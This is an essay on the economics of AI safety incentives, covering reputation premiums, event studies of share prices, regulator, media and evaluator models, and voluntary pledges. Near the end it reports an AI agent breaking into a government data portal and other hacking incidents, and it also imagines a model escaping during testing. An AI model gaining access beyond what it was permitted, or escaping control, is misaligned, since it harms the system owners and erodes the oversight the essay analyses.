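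Klein and Leffler (1981) argue in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that firms always cheat at the price ordinary competition produces. Competition pushes the price down to 10, where a careful seller makes no profit and has nothing to lose by cheating. Customers who understand this expect careless goods whatever the seller promises, so they pay no more than 6. The careful version then disappears from the market, even if everyone who values safety would gladly pay 10 for it. Klein and Leffler assume that customers immediately tell one another about any cheating, but find that this does not prevent it unless the price includes a premium, which they compare to "protection money".

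Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper published in revised form in 1983, explains why firms need not make an overall profit from the premium. A new firm has no reputation, so it must sell its first careful unit at 6 and lose 4. If customers always notice quality, it then earns a premium of 0.4 in every later period, which is worth exactly 4 today. In Klein and Leffler's account, competing firms spend the expected premium on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as advertising or an expensive shopfront, which act like a deposit that a firm forfeits if it cheats. Production assets can serve the same purpose if the firm could not resell them. By this logic, a developer's brand is stronger collateral than its data centre, which other companies would rent.

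A legal minimum standard lowers the price needed to keep a seller honest. Suppose customers catch one cheat in ten. If the law forbids anything that costs less than 8 to produce, a seller saves only 2 by cheating, and the price that keeps it honest falls from 14 to 12. Shapiro finds that buyers who want high quality gain from such a standard, while those who would have preferred the cheapest product lose. This effect differs from that of weak rules that let a developer leave safety work to its customers, because in this model each seller controls the safety of its own product.

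### What a race does to the premium

Racing firms often compete for users on price, and a low price removes the immediate reason to keep them. If a product costs a developer 10 to make and sells for 9, the developer saves money whenever a customer leaves. It still wants to keep customers if it expects to charge them more later, but then it mostly fears losing the prize at the end of the race.

A short race also raises *r*, which measures how heavily the firm discounts later profit. One firm in the earlier examples discounted next year's profit by 5 per cent and saw a 30 per cent chance of the race ending within a year. If its ordinary sales end with the race, its *r* is about 0.5. If it instead sees an even chance of the race ending within a year, its *r* is about 1.1. The table shows the lowest price at which each firm stays careful.

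| Chance per year that customers discover cheating | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 (30% chance the race ends) | *r* = 1.1 (50% chance the race ends) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 10.4 | 12.0 | 14.4 |
| **50%** | 10.8 | 14.0 | 18.8 |
| **10%** | 14.0 | 30.2 | 54.2 |

These prices are based on the assumption that a cheat sells no more than an honest firm. Klein and Leffler point out that a cheat wants to sell as much as it can before customers find out, because its units cost less to make. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, some premium still deters cheating as long as the cheat sells less than 20 times as much as an honest firm. At an *r* of 1.1, that limit falls to about 0.9 times, so a firm that could double its sales by cutting corners would cheat at any price. Software companies come closer to this limit than factories do, because they can add customers faster.

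If cutting corners also improves the firm's chance of winning the race, the firm gains the value of that improvement as well as the money it saves. The firm with a turnover of 50 billion dollars could gain 5 billion by skipping safety tests. If it makes a yearly profit of 5 billion from its customers, their future business is worth 50 billion at an *r* of 0.1. If they discover the shortcut one time in ten and all leave, the expected loss is 5 billion, just enough to deter the firm. With a 30 per cent chance that the race ends within a year, the expected loss is only about 1 billion. It is smaller still if the shortcut succeeds, since customers of a firm that has won the whole market may have nobody else to buy from.

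Rare disasters cause a separate problem, because customers of a careless firm may see nothing wrong for years. If the only sign of carelessness is an accident once in a hundred years, the price has to be 50, five times the cost of careful production, to keep firms careful. If careful firms also have accidents, once in a thousand years, and lose their customers as a result, the price has to be about 55, because the reward for being careful is less certain.

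### Buyers who cannot judge or cannot leave

Shapiro treats several of the difficulties customers have in judging quality as if they were increases in the interest rate. Customers may buy rarely, find out late, change their opinion of a firm slowly, or be unable to assess some features even after years of use, and his example of such features is safety features. In the example, a five-year delay before customers notice a change in quality raises the required price from 10.4 to 12.4, even if they always notice eventually.

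Buyers also need to know what careful production costs. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a price of 14 includes enough profit to keep the seller honest or only reflects an inefficient firm. Klein and Leffler argue that when buyers lack this knowledge, they can learn from heavy spending on advertising, whatever the advertisement is about, because a firm that spends so much must expect to recover the money from future sales. But in a race for a dominant position, a firm may spend heavily because it expects to win the whole market, and buyers cannot distinguish this from a plan to serve them well for decades.

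Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studies buyers who judge quality imperfectly even after using a product. In the model, high-quality firms still end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in more new ones. This gives firms much more reason to fix defects that some customers experience every month, such as wrong answers from a chatbot, than to prevent a danger that no customer has yet experienced.

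Switching costs weaken the threat of losing customers, even when customers know everything. If only half of a firm's customers leave after discovering carelessness, because the others have built their own systems around its product, the firm loses half as much. This has the same effect on the formula as halving *d*. When customers discover one cheat in ten, the required price rises from 14 to 18. But a firm can charge captive customers more, so it has more to lose if they do leave. Which effect is stronger depends on whether a scandal is serious enough to make them leave.

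### Harm to outsiders

So far, *d* has been the chance that customers find out about carelessness, on the assumption that they then leave. But customers may know about the carelessness and stay if it harms somebody else. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999) gives the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The fishermen downstream suffer, but they do not buy electroplating, so they cannot take their business elsewhere. The company's customers could, but they have little reason to, because the metal is plated just as well as before.

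Customers may object to pollution on moral grounds and join a boycott, or infer that a company that falsifies its pollution records also falsifies its quality checks. In the formula, if everyone hears about the pollution but only one customer in ten leaves, the result is the same as a one in ten chance of discovery, and the price has to be 14. If one in a hundred leaves, the price has to be 50.

Investors are in much the same position as customers. Shareholders lose money only when a company has to pay for the damage or its sales fall. Fines and liability therefore determine how much of the harm to outsiders affects a company's share price, so share prices are useful for distinguishing legal from reputational penalties.

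### What share prices show

An event study compares a company's share price in the days around a piece of news with the price expected from general market movements. The difference, called the abnormal return, estimates what the news cost shareholders. Researchers then subtract the fines, damages and clean-up bills, and treat the rest as lost reputation.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, applied this method to American companies that broke environmental law. They found that the companies lost about as much market value as the legal penalties, and that companies with larger penalties lost more. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and measured abnormal returns over two days around the first press report. Shares fell by an average of 1.69 per cent when the report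 concerned an allegation and 1.58 per cent when it concerned formal charges.

Legal costs were large enough to explain these losses. Where the economists could find figures, fines and damages averaged 13.2 million dollars, and the cost of cleaning up or complying averaged 93.6 million. After they excluded cases that the press first reported at settlement, lost reputation accounted for about a fifth of the fall in value, a share statistically indistinguishable from zero. Earlier work by Karpoff and Lott on companies that defrauded customers, suppliers or other trading partners found that lost reputation made up more than 90 per cent of the penalty.

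The economists studied many kinds of violation, from false reports to a ruptured tank that spread radioactive gas over part of Oklahoma, and they relied on one newspaper, which favours newsworthy cases. Their data also end before social media and before investors paid much attention to environmental ratings. But *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the study, confirmed the original result and again found no significant reputational penalty in more recent data. Average fines had risen but had shrunk relative to the companies' value, and the falls in share prices had shrunk too. Greater attention from the public and investors has apparently not made up for this decline.

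A weakness of all such American studies is that the news comes out in stages. The press reports an investigation, then charges, then a settlement, and private lawsuits may follow, so researchers have to guess how much investors expected at each point. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) avoids this problem by studying Britain, where financial regulators at the time announced a case only once, after they had reached a decision and set the penalty, and where shareholders rarely sued afterwards. Of 341 enforcement cases between 2001 and early 2011, 83 involved listed companies or their subsidiaries, and 40 of these remained after the study excluded cases with leaks, unclear compensation or other news at the same time.

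| Who the misconduct harmed | Cases | Examples | Average abnormal return over three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Customers or investors** | 26 | Mis-sold products, misleading advertisements, late announcements to shareholders | −2.62% |
| **Others** | 14 | Weak checks on money laundering, market manipulation, failure to report trades | +0.24% |
| **All** | 40 | | −1.68% |

The loss in cases that harmed customers or investors was large and did not reverse over the following ten days. Lost reputation came to nearly nine times the financial penalty and was unrelated to its size. Penalties averaged only 0.26 per cent of a company's market value across the sample. The small rise in the other 14 cases was not statistically significant, and with so few cases the estimate is also compatible with a true fall of about 2 per cent. The difference between the two groups was significant, however, and it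 agrees with the American evidence from a different industry and legal system.

Armour and colleagues argue in a VoxEU column that regulators should therefore impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties. Given the averages above, a fine for such harm would have to be roughly ten times as large to cost a firm as much in total as harming its own customers does.

Even the larger loss would not deter much in a race. The illustrative firm raised its chance of winning 100 billion dollars from 33.3 to 38.3 per cent, which increased its expected prize by 15 per cent. If the firm's whole value lies in that prize, a guaranteed 2.6 per cent fall in its value offsets about a sixth of the gain. Companies in ordinary markets also break the rules for much smaller gains.

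### Share prices after AI incidents

An event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies found that they reduced the companies' value, with larger losses for small companies and for later failures. Failures of accuracy caused the largest losses, followed by safety, privacy and then fairness. This order is roughly what the theory predicts, because customers notice wrong answers directly, while unfair decisions often harm people they never meet. *When AI ethics fail and trigger negative spillovers on customer firms* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the damage from ethical failures can also spread to companies that buy from the offender. Business customers therefore have their own reason to ask how careful a supplier is.

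*The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Renjie, 2026) compares how companies with high and low scores for environmental, social and governance conduct fared after the release of ChatGPT, allowing for how much each stood to gain from AI. Over the next two weeks, the low scorers did worse by 4 percentage points. Most of the gap came from the social part of the score, especially data privacy and security, and option prices implied that investors saw a greater risk of large losses. Investors seem to have treated careful companies as safer. But the study measures what investors feared from companies in general when a technology arrived, not how they respond when a particular company cuts corners.

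Measuring that response is harder for AI than for paper mills or banks, for several reasons:

- **News about one company moves others.** Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) explains that AI news can shift an entire industry, and sometimes the wider market. If a company falls by 5 per cent after an accident and its industry index falls by 2 per cent because of the same accident, a study that uses the index as its benchmark finds a loss of only 3.
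- **Legal and reputational losses are hard to separate.** The American and British studies could subtract penalties. After an AI incident nobody yet knows the penalty, so a fall in the share price may reflect expected lawsuits or new laws.
- **Many developers have no share price that an event study could use.** A private company cannot appear in such a study, and in a large listed one a single AI product may be too small a part of the business to register.
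- **Investors see little of what goes wrong.** Oxford Economics' *Mapping the unknown* describes the AI risks in company filings as generic, with little about how often things fail or how badly.

Microsoft's annual report of August 2018 is a typical example of generic disclosure. In it, Microsoft warned investors that flawed algorithms or biased data could lead to "brand or reputational harm", according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a comparison of 1,901 AI incidents with corporate disclosures. Such a warning alerts investors to a risk but does not help them distinguish a careful company from a careless one.

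Investors also price some AI risks and not others. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles by domain of risk and tested whether shares more exposed to news in each domain earned different returns. The main result concerned news about information, governance and regulation, which is again closer to the legal risks companies face than to the harm they may do to outsiders.

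There is less direct evidence on customers. *RealHarm* (2025) reviews documented failures of chatbots and similar applications, and finds that almost 90 per cent damaged the reputation of the company that deployed them. In about a fifth of those cases the consequences were severe, often because the company took the system offline, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay. Legal liability arose in just over 10 per cent. The review covers only failures that became public, which are more likely to damage a reputation, so 90 per cent is probably too high for failures in general. It also covers harm to the companies that deploy chatbots rather than to the developers of the underlying models. A customer who gets a bad answer from a delivery firm's chatbot blames the delivery firm, and may not know which developer built the model.

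### When one firm's accident hurts them all

If customers cannot tell firms apart, they blame the whole industry for one firm's carelessness. Klein and Leffler note that all firms then share the losses from low quality, so each has too little reason to maintain its own. In Jean Tirole's 1996 theory of collective reputation, a group's bad name can outlast the members who earned it.

Suppose five equal firms share a reputation, and each sells at a price of 20 with the costs used above. Customers discover a shortcut one time in ten. When they do, they cut their purchases by as much as the offending firm sells, but spread the cut evenly over all five firms. The lost business is worth 100 (a profit of 10 in every period, at an interest rate of 0.1), so each shortcut costs the five firms a total of 10 on average. The firm that takes the shortcut saves 4 and bears only 2 of the loss, so it cuts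 corners. The price would have to reach 30 for the firm to stay careful. If customers knew which firm to blame, any price above 14 would be enough.

Each time one firm takes the shortcut, the other four lose 8 between them. They would therefore pay up to 8 to prevent it, while 2 would be enough to make the careful choice worthwhile for the offender. This gives an industry a motive to police itself, as chemical companies and nuclear power operators have tried to do. But the four would still have to settle who pays, and each would prefer that the other three did.

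A very bad accident may instead destroy trust in every firm, as some expect of an AI catastrophe. The offender then loses as much as if it alone had lost trust, but its rivals can now ruin it however careful it is. If each of four rivals has a 5 per cent chance per period of causing such an accident, their conduct alone gives the industry a nearly 19 per cent chance of collapse in each period. A careful firm therefore values future profits less, and the price needed to keep it careful rises from 14 to 24.

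Shared blame can still improve conduct after an incident. *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* starts from the argument that when an industry leader is sued over pollution, investors and others re-examine its competitors, which then have reason to cut their own emissions and disclose more. Brattle observed that AI news about one company moves related shares, which suggests that investors regard AI companies partly as a group.

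How reputation affects safety depends on whom customers blame for an accident. If they blame the firm, they move to its competitors, which profit from the accident and have no reason to prevent it. If they blame the technology, competitors lose business too and have a reason to intervene, but each firm has less incentive to prevent its own accidents. For both incentives to be strong, customers must be able to tell careful firms from careless ones and still worry about the technology as a whole.

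### Safety as a selling point

Competition can also push firms towards safety, if enough customers want it and can recognise it. Suppose that in the two-firm game some customers leave an unsafe firm for a safe one, and that their business is worth 2.5. If both firms start out unsafe, one of them can raise its payoff from 1 to 2.5 by becoming safe. Its rival would then earn 2.5 instead of the usual 5 for a lone unsafe firm, so it does better to become safe too and earn 3. Both firms end up safe without a fine.

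With fewer customers who care about safety, the market splits. If their business is worth 1.5, a firm still gains by becoming the safe one, but its rival earns 3.5 by staying unsafe and doesn't follow. The safe firm then serves those customers, while its rival competes on speed. If their business is worth less than 1, neither firm gains by becoming safe.

These requirements are higher in a race. If the lead from being the only fast developer is worth another 4, the rival will develop safely too only if it would otherwise lose customers worth 6. That is impossible, because all its customers together are worth 5. Safety can therefore be a selling point in a market for everyday products but fail to be one in a contest for dominance, even if the same two companies compete in both.

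The studies of investors and chatbots described above suggest that carelessness towards customers can be costly. None shows the outcome predicted by the hopeful case, in which a developer wins customers through safety work and its rivals copy that work.

There is also reason to expect any such success to fade. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal repeatedly with developers and can pay a small cost to check whether a product is safe. A developer earns a benefit when a user adopts its product and pays extra to make it safe. With ten rounds, a benefit of 4 and a safety cost of 1, a safe developer earns 3 per round. If there is no penalty, an unsafe developer averages 0.4 per round against users who check and then leave, but 4 against users who always trust it. Checking therefore makes safety profitable. But once nearly every developer is safe, users who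 skip the checks do just as well and save the cost of checking. They become more common, and unsafe developers can return.

Bashir and colleagues find that safe products become widely adopted only when the penalty for unsafe ones exceeds the extra cost of safety, which their model sets at 1, and occasional checks are still worthwhile for users. Customers' choices help in this model but do not replace a sanction.

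Liability can also create demand for safety where customers would otherwise be indifferent. A hospital that has to compensate patients for harm caused by an AI tool will pay more for a careful developer's product, even though the patients never dealt with the developer. In the formula, this third-party harm then counts as harm to a customer. This works only if the hospital can pay what it owes and can tell which developers are careful. Customer liability doesn't help people harmed by a system that no solvent customer deployed, such as a model that escapes during testing, before anyone has bought it.

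## Users, press, evaluators and regulators as watchers

Fines and lost sales deter a developer only if somebody finds out what it did and has a reason to act on it. Finding out costs money, and an inspector, a journalist or a customer may be better off not checking. In several models, the watchers therefore have their own payoffs, which determine when watching is worth the cost.

### Regulators with no reason to enforce

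Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model users, developers and regulators, each of whom copies more successful members of its own group. A user adopts an AI product or stays away. A developer does the safety work, at a cost of 0.5, or skips it. A regulator enforces the rules, at a cost of 0.5, or saves the money. Each adoption is worth 4 to the developer and 4 to the regulator, whose funding grows with the use of AI. An enforcing regulator fines an unsafe developer 1.5 and spends another 0.5 on imposing the fine. A government may also reward the regulator for each violation it catches. The payoffs when the user adopts are:

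| Developer | Regulator | Developer earns | Regulator earns without a reward | Regulator earns with a reward of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | Enforces | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| **Safe** | Does not enforce | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
| **Unsafe** | Enforces | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
| **Unsafe** | Does not enforce | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The fine is three times the cost of safety work, so it would deter any developer that expected to pay it. But without a reward, the regulator always earns more by not enforcing. Regulators stop enforcing, developers stop their safety work, and a larger fine would make no difference because nobody would impose it.

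With a reward of 2, regulators do better by enforcing if more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers do better by being safe if more than a third of regulators enforce. This produces a cycle. When unsafe products are common, regulators start to enforce and developers become safe. Regulators then find nothing to catch and stop enforcing, and unsafe products return. If users keep adopting, a third of developers are unsafe on average over the cycle.

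Doubling the fine to 3 would not change that average. Half as much enforcement would deter developers, so half as many regulators would enforce. Halving the cost of enforcement would cut the unsafe share to a sixth, because regulators would find it worthwhile to pursue rarer violations.

The cycle requires users to adopt AI even when many products are unsafe, which makes sense only if an unsafe product is still of some use to them. In simulations by Alalawi and colleagues, users never come to trust AI if unsafe products harm them, and the reward then fails because there are no sales to regulate.

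### Users who look at the regulator's record

In a second version of the model, users know whether the regulator enforces and adopt only if it does. A regulator that skips enforcement saves 0.5 but loses the 4 it would have received from adoption, so enforcing is worthwhile even when every developer is safe. At this low cost of enforcement, Alalawi and colleagues find safe development and wide adoption at every level of reward, whether unsafe AI is harmful or merely less useful.

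Users in this version either check the regulator's record or never adopt. Suppose instead that some adopt without checking. If all developers are safe, enforcement brings the regulator 4 for every user who checks and costs it 0.5 per adopter, so the regulator gains from enforcing as long as more than one adopter in eight checks. When enforcement costs are low, a minority of attentive users can therefore give the regulator enough reason to enforce, which also protects users who don't check.

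When enforcement costs 5, even universal attention does not sustain it, because the regulator earns only 4 from adoption. Large rewards for catching violations then bring back some enforcement, but only in cycles, and only if unsafe AI does not harm users. Alalawi and colleagues consider high costs plausible, since testing the largest models requires the same computing power and specialists that developers want. They recommend public spending on testing capacity and a register of models, so that users can tell which evaluation applies to which system.

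The assumption that a regulator's funding depends on users trusting AI is harder to defend. A regulator with a fixed public budget loses no funding when users stop trusting AI, so users' attention to its record gives it no reason to enforce. Its motive has to come from politicians, courts or its own staff's sense of duty, none of which the model includes.

### Reporters instead of regulators

Users also need a source of information about developers or regulators. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the state and lets users rely on the press. A careful outlet identifies a developer as safe or unsafe with accuracy *a*, and its readers pay for the investigation. A careless outlet is free but no more accurate than a coin toss. Users can also choose to always adopt the technology or never adopt it.

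A developer earns 0.4 per adoption. If every user follows the careful outlet, a safe developer makes the sale with probability *a* and an unsafe one with probability 1 − *a*, so safety work pays if

(2*a* − 1) × 0.4 > cost of safety

| Accuracy of the outlet | Highest cost of safety that reporting can sustain |
|---|---|
| **90%** | 0.32 |
| **75%** | 0.20 |
| **60%** | 0.08 |
| **50%** | 0 |

The limits are tighter in the simulations because some users ignore the careful outlet. With 90 per cent accuracy, safe development and adoption break down when safety costs more than about 0.25 or a report costs more than about 0.35. The limit of 0.35 looks high because, in the main example, a report with 90 per cent accuracy is never worth more than about 0.21 to its reader. In that example, a safe product is worth 0.4 to the user and an unsafe one does 0.8 of damage.

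Demand for reports also depends on how developers behave. If a report costs 0.05, it is worth buying only while between 30 and 88 per cent of developers are safe. Below that range users do better not to adopt, and above it they do better to adopt without reading. Careful journalism therefore loses readers when it succeeds in making developers safe. Unsafe developers then return to exploit the users who adopt without reading, and the audience grows again.

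The cycle can also fail to start. In an example where safety costs 0.2, a population keeps cycling if half its developers are safe at the start, but if only 45 per cent are, it ends with no adoption and no safety work. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried nearly 1.2 million starting mixtures at a lower cost of safety, and 38.6 per cent collapsed in this way. Collapse was not permanent in simulations where users and developers occasionally switched strategies at random.

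Correia da Fonseca and colleagues describe two cases in which public exposure led AI companies to change their behaviour. Google adjusted its AI search answers in 2024 after a suggestion to put glue in pizza sauce went viral. OpenAI dropped contract clauses that stopped departing employees from criticising the company after the news site Vox exposed them. In the first case, users could see the fault for themselves. The model covers only harm of that kind, because its users avoid unsafe products to protect themselves and no one else is harmed.

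### What makes an investigation worthwhile

Journalists can cut corners too. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add commentators who choose between investigating and guessing. They gain reputation when their recommendation is right and lose it when it is wrong. Investigating pays if

share of users who follow × chance that a guess is wrong × (gain from being right + loss from being wrong) > cost of investigating

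If every user follows the commentator and a guess is wrong half the time, the gain and loss must add up to more than 1 when an investigation costs 0.5, and more than 10 when it costs 5. If guesses are wrong only one time in ten, the thresholds rise to 5 and 50. A commentator who calls every developer safe would rarely be wrong in a mostly safe industry, so commentators gain least from investigating where violations are rarest.

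Balabanova and colleagues also compare commentators who investigate developers with commentators who investigate regulators. If commentators reliably expose unsafe developers, users avoid those developers, who then earn nothing instead of 4. That loss is larger than the fine of 1.5, so developers do the safety work even though regulators stop enforcing. If commentators expose lax regulators instead, the outcome is similar to when users check the regulator's record, and it also fails when enforcement is expensive.

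Reporting on developers therefore works better in the model, but it depends on customers leaving. The share-price studies described earlier suggest that customers and investors react little to harm suffered by outsiders. For that kind of harm, exposing a regulator that fails to act may be more useful, if voters or politicians respond.

### When trust replaces checking

People who use a service every day repeatedly decide whether to check it. Bashir and colleagues, whose model of repeated dealings is discussed under reputation, define trust as checking less often. Some of their users check every round and stop adopting when the product is unsafe. Others check until they have seen three safe rounds in a row, then adopt routinely and check one round in four. Distrustful users check until they have seen three unsafe rounds in a row, then stay away and check one round in four. The remaining users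 either always adopt or never do.

In the simulations, the user and the developer each gain 4 a round from adoption, safety lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, the penalty for unsafe development is only 0.1, and a relationship lasts ten rounds. With these values, a developer does better by being safe as long as at least about 11 per cent of users check.

No single user has a reason to be among that 11 per cent once developers are safe, because checking costs money and finds nothing. From the payoffs, one can work out when at least one type of checking user does better than both a blind adopter and a user who stays away:

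| Cost of one check | Share of safe developers at which checking pays |
|---|---|
| **0.1** | 3–93% |
| **0.5** | 8–49% |
| **1** | 16–20% |

In the simulations, when the cost of checking is low, users keep checking until nearly all developers are safe, and safe development prevails. At a cost of 0.5, users find checking worthwhile only once most products are unsafe, so safety rises and falls in cycles. At a cost of 1, almost nobody ever checks. More users adopt products without checking, developers exploit this, and users abandon the technology.

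Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers that learn by trial and error and choose at random 1 per cent of the time. Most developers stayed safe at a checking cost of 1, but safe development collapsed at a cost of 2. When the share of random choices rose to 10 per cent, 56 per cent of developers remained safe at a cost of 2. The random choices helped because some users kept checking when it did not benefit them. Publicly funded auditors could do this checking deliberately.

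### Language models in the three roles

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play the roles of user, developer and regulator. They used the payoffs of Alalawi and colleagues, with an enforcement cost of 0.5 or 5 and an unsafe product worth either 0.8 or −0.4 to the user. OpenAI's GPT-4o played all three roles in some runs, and Mistral Large did in others. The agents could not communicate.

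In one-round games, conditional trust, which lets users make adoption depend on the regulator's record, had opposite effects on the two models. GPT-4o users mostly did not adopt without it. With it, they mostly adopted, and developers and regulators mostly complied, with more lapses when enforcement costs were high. Mistral's agents tended to adopt and comply without conditional trust, but with it the outcome was no adoption, unsafe products and no enforcement, even when enforcement costs were low.

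The payoffs do not justify this refusal to adopt. A user who never adopts can do better than one who adopts only under an enforcing regulator, but only if unsafe products are harmful and more than 91 per cent of developers are unsafe despite the enforcement.

Over ten rounds, the GPT-4o agents playing developers and regulators started out compliant and became less so, while those playing users kept a low level of trust. Mistral's agents complied less at first and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues also gave one agent at a time a personality, such as a risk-averse user or a strict regulator, in the one-round game where trust was conditional, enforcement was cheap and unsafe products were harmful. With either model, most of these games ended with users not adopting, developers not doing safety work and regulators not enforcing.

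Balabanova and colleagues ran a one-round test of their four-party game with the same two models. Commentators investigated when the reputational reward was high, and regulators mostly did not enforce. Developers behaved safely more often when commentators investigated them than when commentators investigated the regulator.

These experiments are weak evidence about real regulators or users. The choice of language model affected the results as much as the rules being tested did, and both models are now well behind the frontier. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesise that the agents' choices reflected both the payoffs and attitudes to AI companies and governments absorbed in training.

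### Reporting deadlines and whistleblowers

Recent laws shorten one part of the monitoring lag in these models, the delay between a developer discovering a critical safety incident and reporting it. California's SB 53 already gives large developers 15 days to report such an incident to the state, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. Neither deadline shortens the time it takes to discover an incident.

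The possible gain from outside scrutiny is large. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and Information Age reported in November that the government did not learn of it until September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists a breach of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face break-in. It also reports that California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

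A reporting deadline also has to make reporting cheaper for the developer than staying silent. Suppose an honest report would cost a developer 10 million dollars in lawsuits and lost contracts, and that this cost would double if the incident came out after a cover-up. If the fine for failing to report is 1 million dollars, staying silent is cheaper on average as long as the chance of exposure is below about 48 per cent.

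Whistleblower protection, which California's law also provides, raises the chance that an employee reveals an incident. If 20 employees know about an incident and each has a 2 per cent chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one does is 33 per cent, and the developer keeps quiet. If protection raises each employee's chance to 5 per cent, the chance that at least one speaks out rises to 64 per cent, and the developer does better to report. In the press models, protected sources also lower the cost of an investigation and make its result more accurate.

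### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can check what customers and journalists never see, but their reports are useful only if the evaluators can publish bad news. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's account before publication (METR, 2026).

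The model of Correia da Fonseca and colleagues can be extended to include a developer's veto over evaluators' reports. If a developer blocks half of all unfavourable reports and users treat silence as good news, the highest cost of safety at which a 90 per cent accurate evaluator can sustain safe development falls from 0.32 to 0.16. If users treat silence as bad news, the developer gains nothing by blocking a report. An evaluator's freedom to announce that a company has withheld a report is therefore nearly as valuable as the freedom to publish the report.

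Under an October 2026 arrangement, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. The company can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic staff may speak to the METR team as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need the company's approval to publish.

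OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to the blogger thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's terms give a team of six four months to produce two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

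These terms give Apollo some protection against a veto, but its access is narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also criticised the lack of access to OpenAI's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Such restrictions lower the accuracy of an evaluation and raise its cost, particularly for problems the evaluators did not know to ask about.

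Evaluators are also less accurate when they have little time. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had two days at OpenAI, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. In the formula for the press, an evaluator that is 60 per cent accurate can sustain only a quarter of the safety cost that a 90 per cent accurate one can.

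Evaluators also have their own incentives. In the model of Balabanova and colleagues, a correct report always improves the watcher's reputation. But an evaluator inside a company may lose its access for making one, since the company chose it and can decline to renew the agreement. An evaluator that values future access more than its reputation for candour is in the same position as the unrewarded regulator, who earns more by ignoring unsafe behaviour.

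## Voluntary pledges, with and without penalties

Evaluators need a standard for judging companies, and in a technology race the companies often write it themselves, as a pledge. The effect of a pledge depends largely on what happens to a firm that breaks it.

### Signing before the race starts

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds a stage before the short two-firm race described earlier. Each firm first decides whether to promise to play safe in every round, and the agreement takes effect only if both sign. If a firm signs and then plays unsafe, a penalty slows it down. A firm that refuses to sign can play unsafe without penalty.

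The model has five strategies:

| Strategy | Signs? | If both firms have signed | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Punisher** | Yes | Safe, and slows down a partner that cheats | Unsafe |
| **Signer that never punishes** | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| **False pledger** | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| **Open risk-taker** | No | Never arises | Unsafe |
| **Safe non-signer** | No | Never arises | Safe |

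Honest signers play safe only with other signers, so they lose nothing when they meet an open risk-taker. With the payoffs used earlier, two safe firms earn 51 a round each and two unsafe firms earn 77 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk of disaster. An honest signer earns 51 against its own kind and 77 × (1 − *p*) against an open risk-taker. The risk-taker earns 77 × (1 − *p*) against everybody except a safe non-signer. Signing is therefore the better strategy when

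51 > 77 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.34

The dilemma zone begins at a disaster risk of 0.34. Without a pledge, safe conduct spreads only when the risk is above 0.78. Below 0.34, firms that openly take risks do better than firms that sign the pledge, and nobody punishes them. The pledge therefore avoids the over-regulation that a cheap sanction on all unsafe firms can cause.

This result fails if firms can sign the pledge and break it without being punished. These false pledgers then earn as much against an honest signer as an unsafe firm earns against a safe one in a race without a pledge, so they displace honest signers at any risk below 0.78.

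The outcome of peer punishment depends on how much the sanction slows the punisher. If it slows the false pledger by 1 step a round and the punisher by only 0.3, the punisher wins the race and false pledgers lose out at every level of risk. If it slows both by 1, punishers have the advantage only above a risk of 0.60, and some false pledgers survive in Han and colleagues' simulations.

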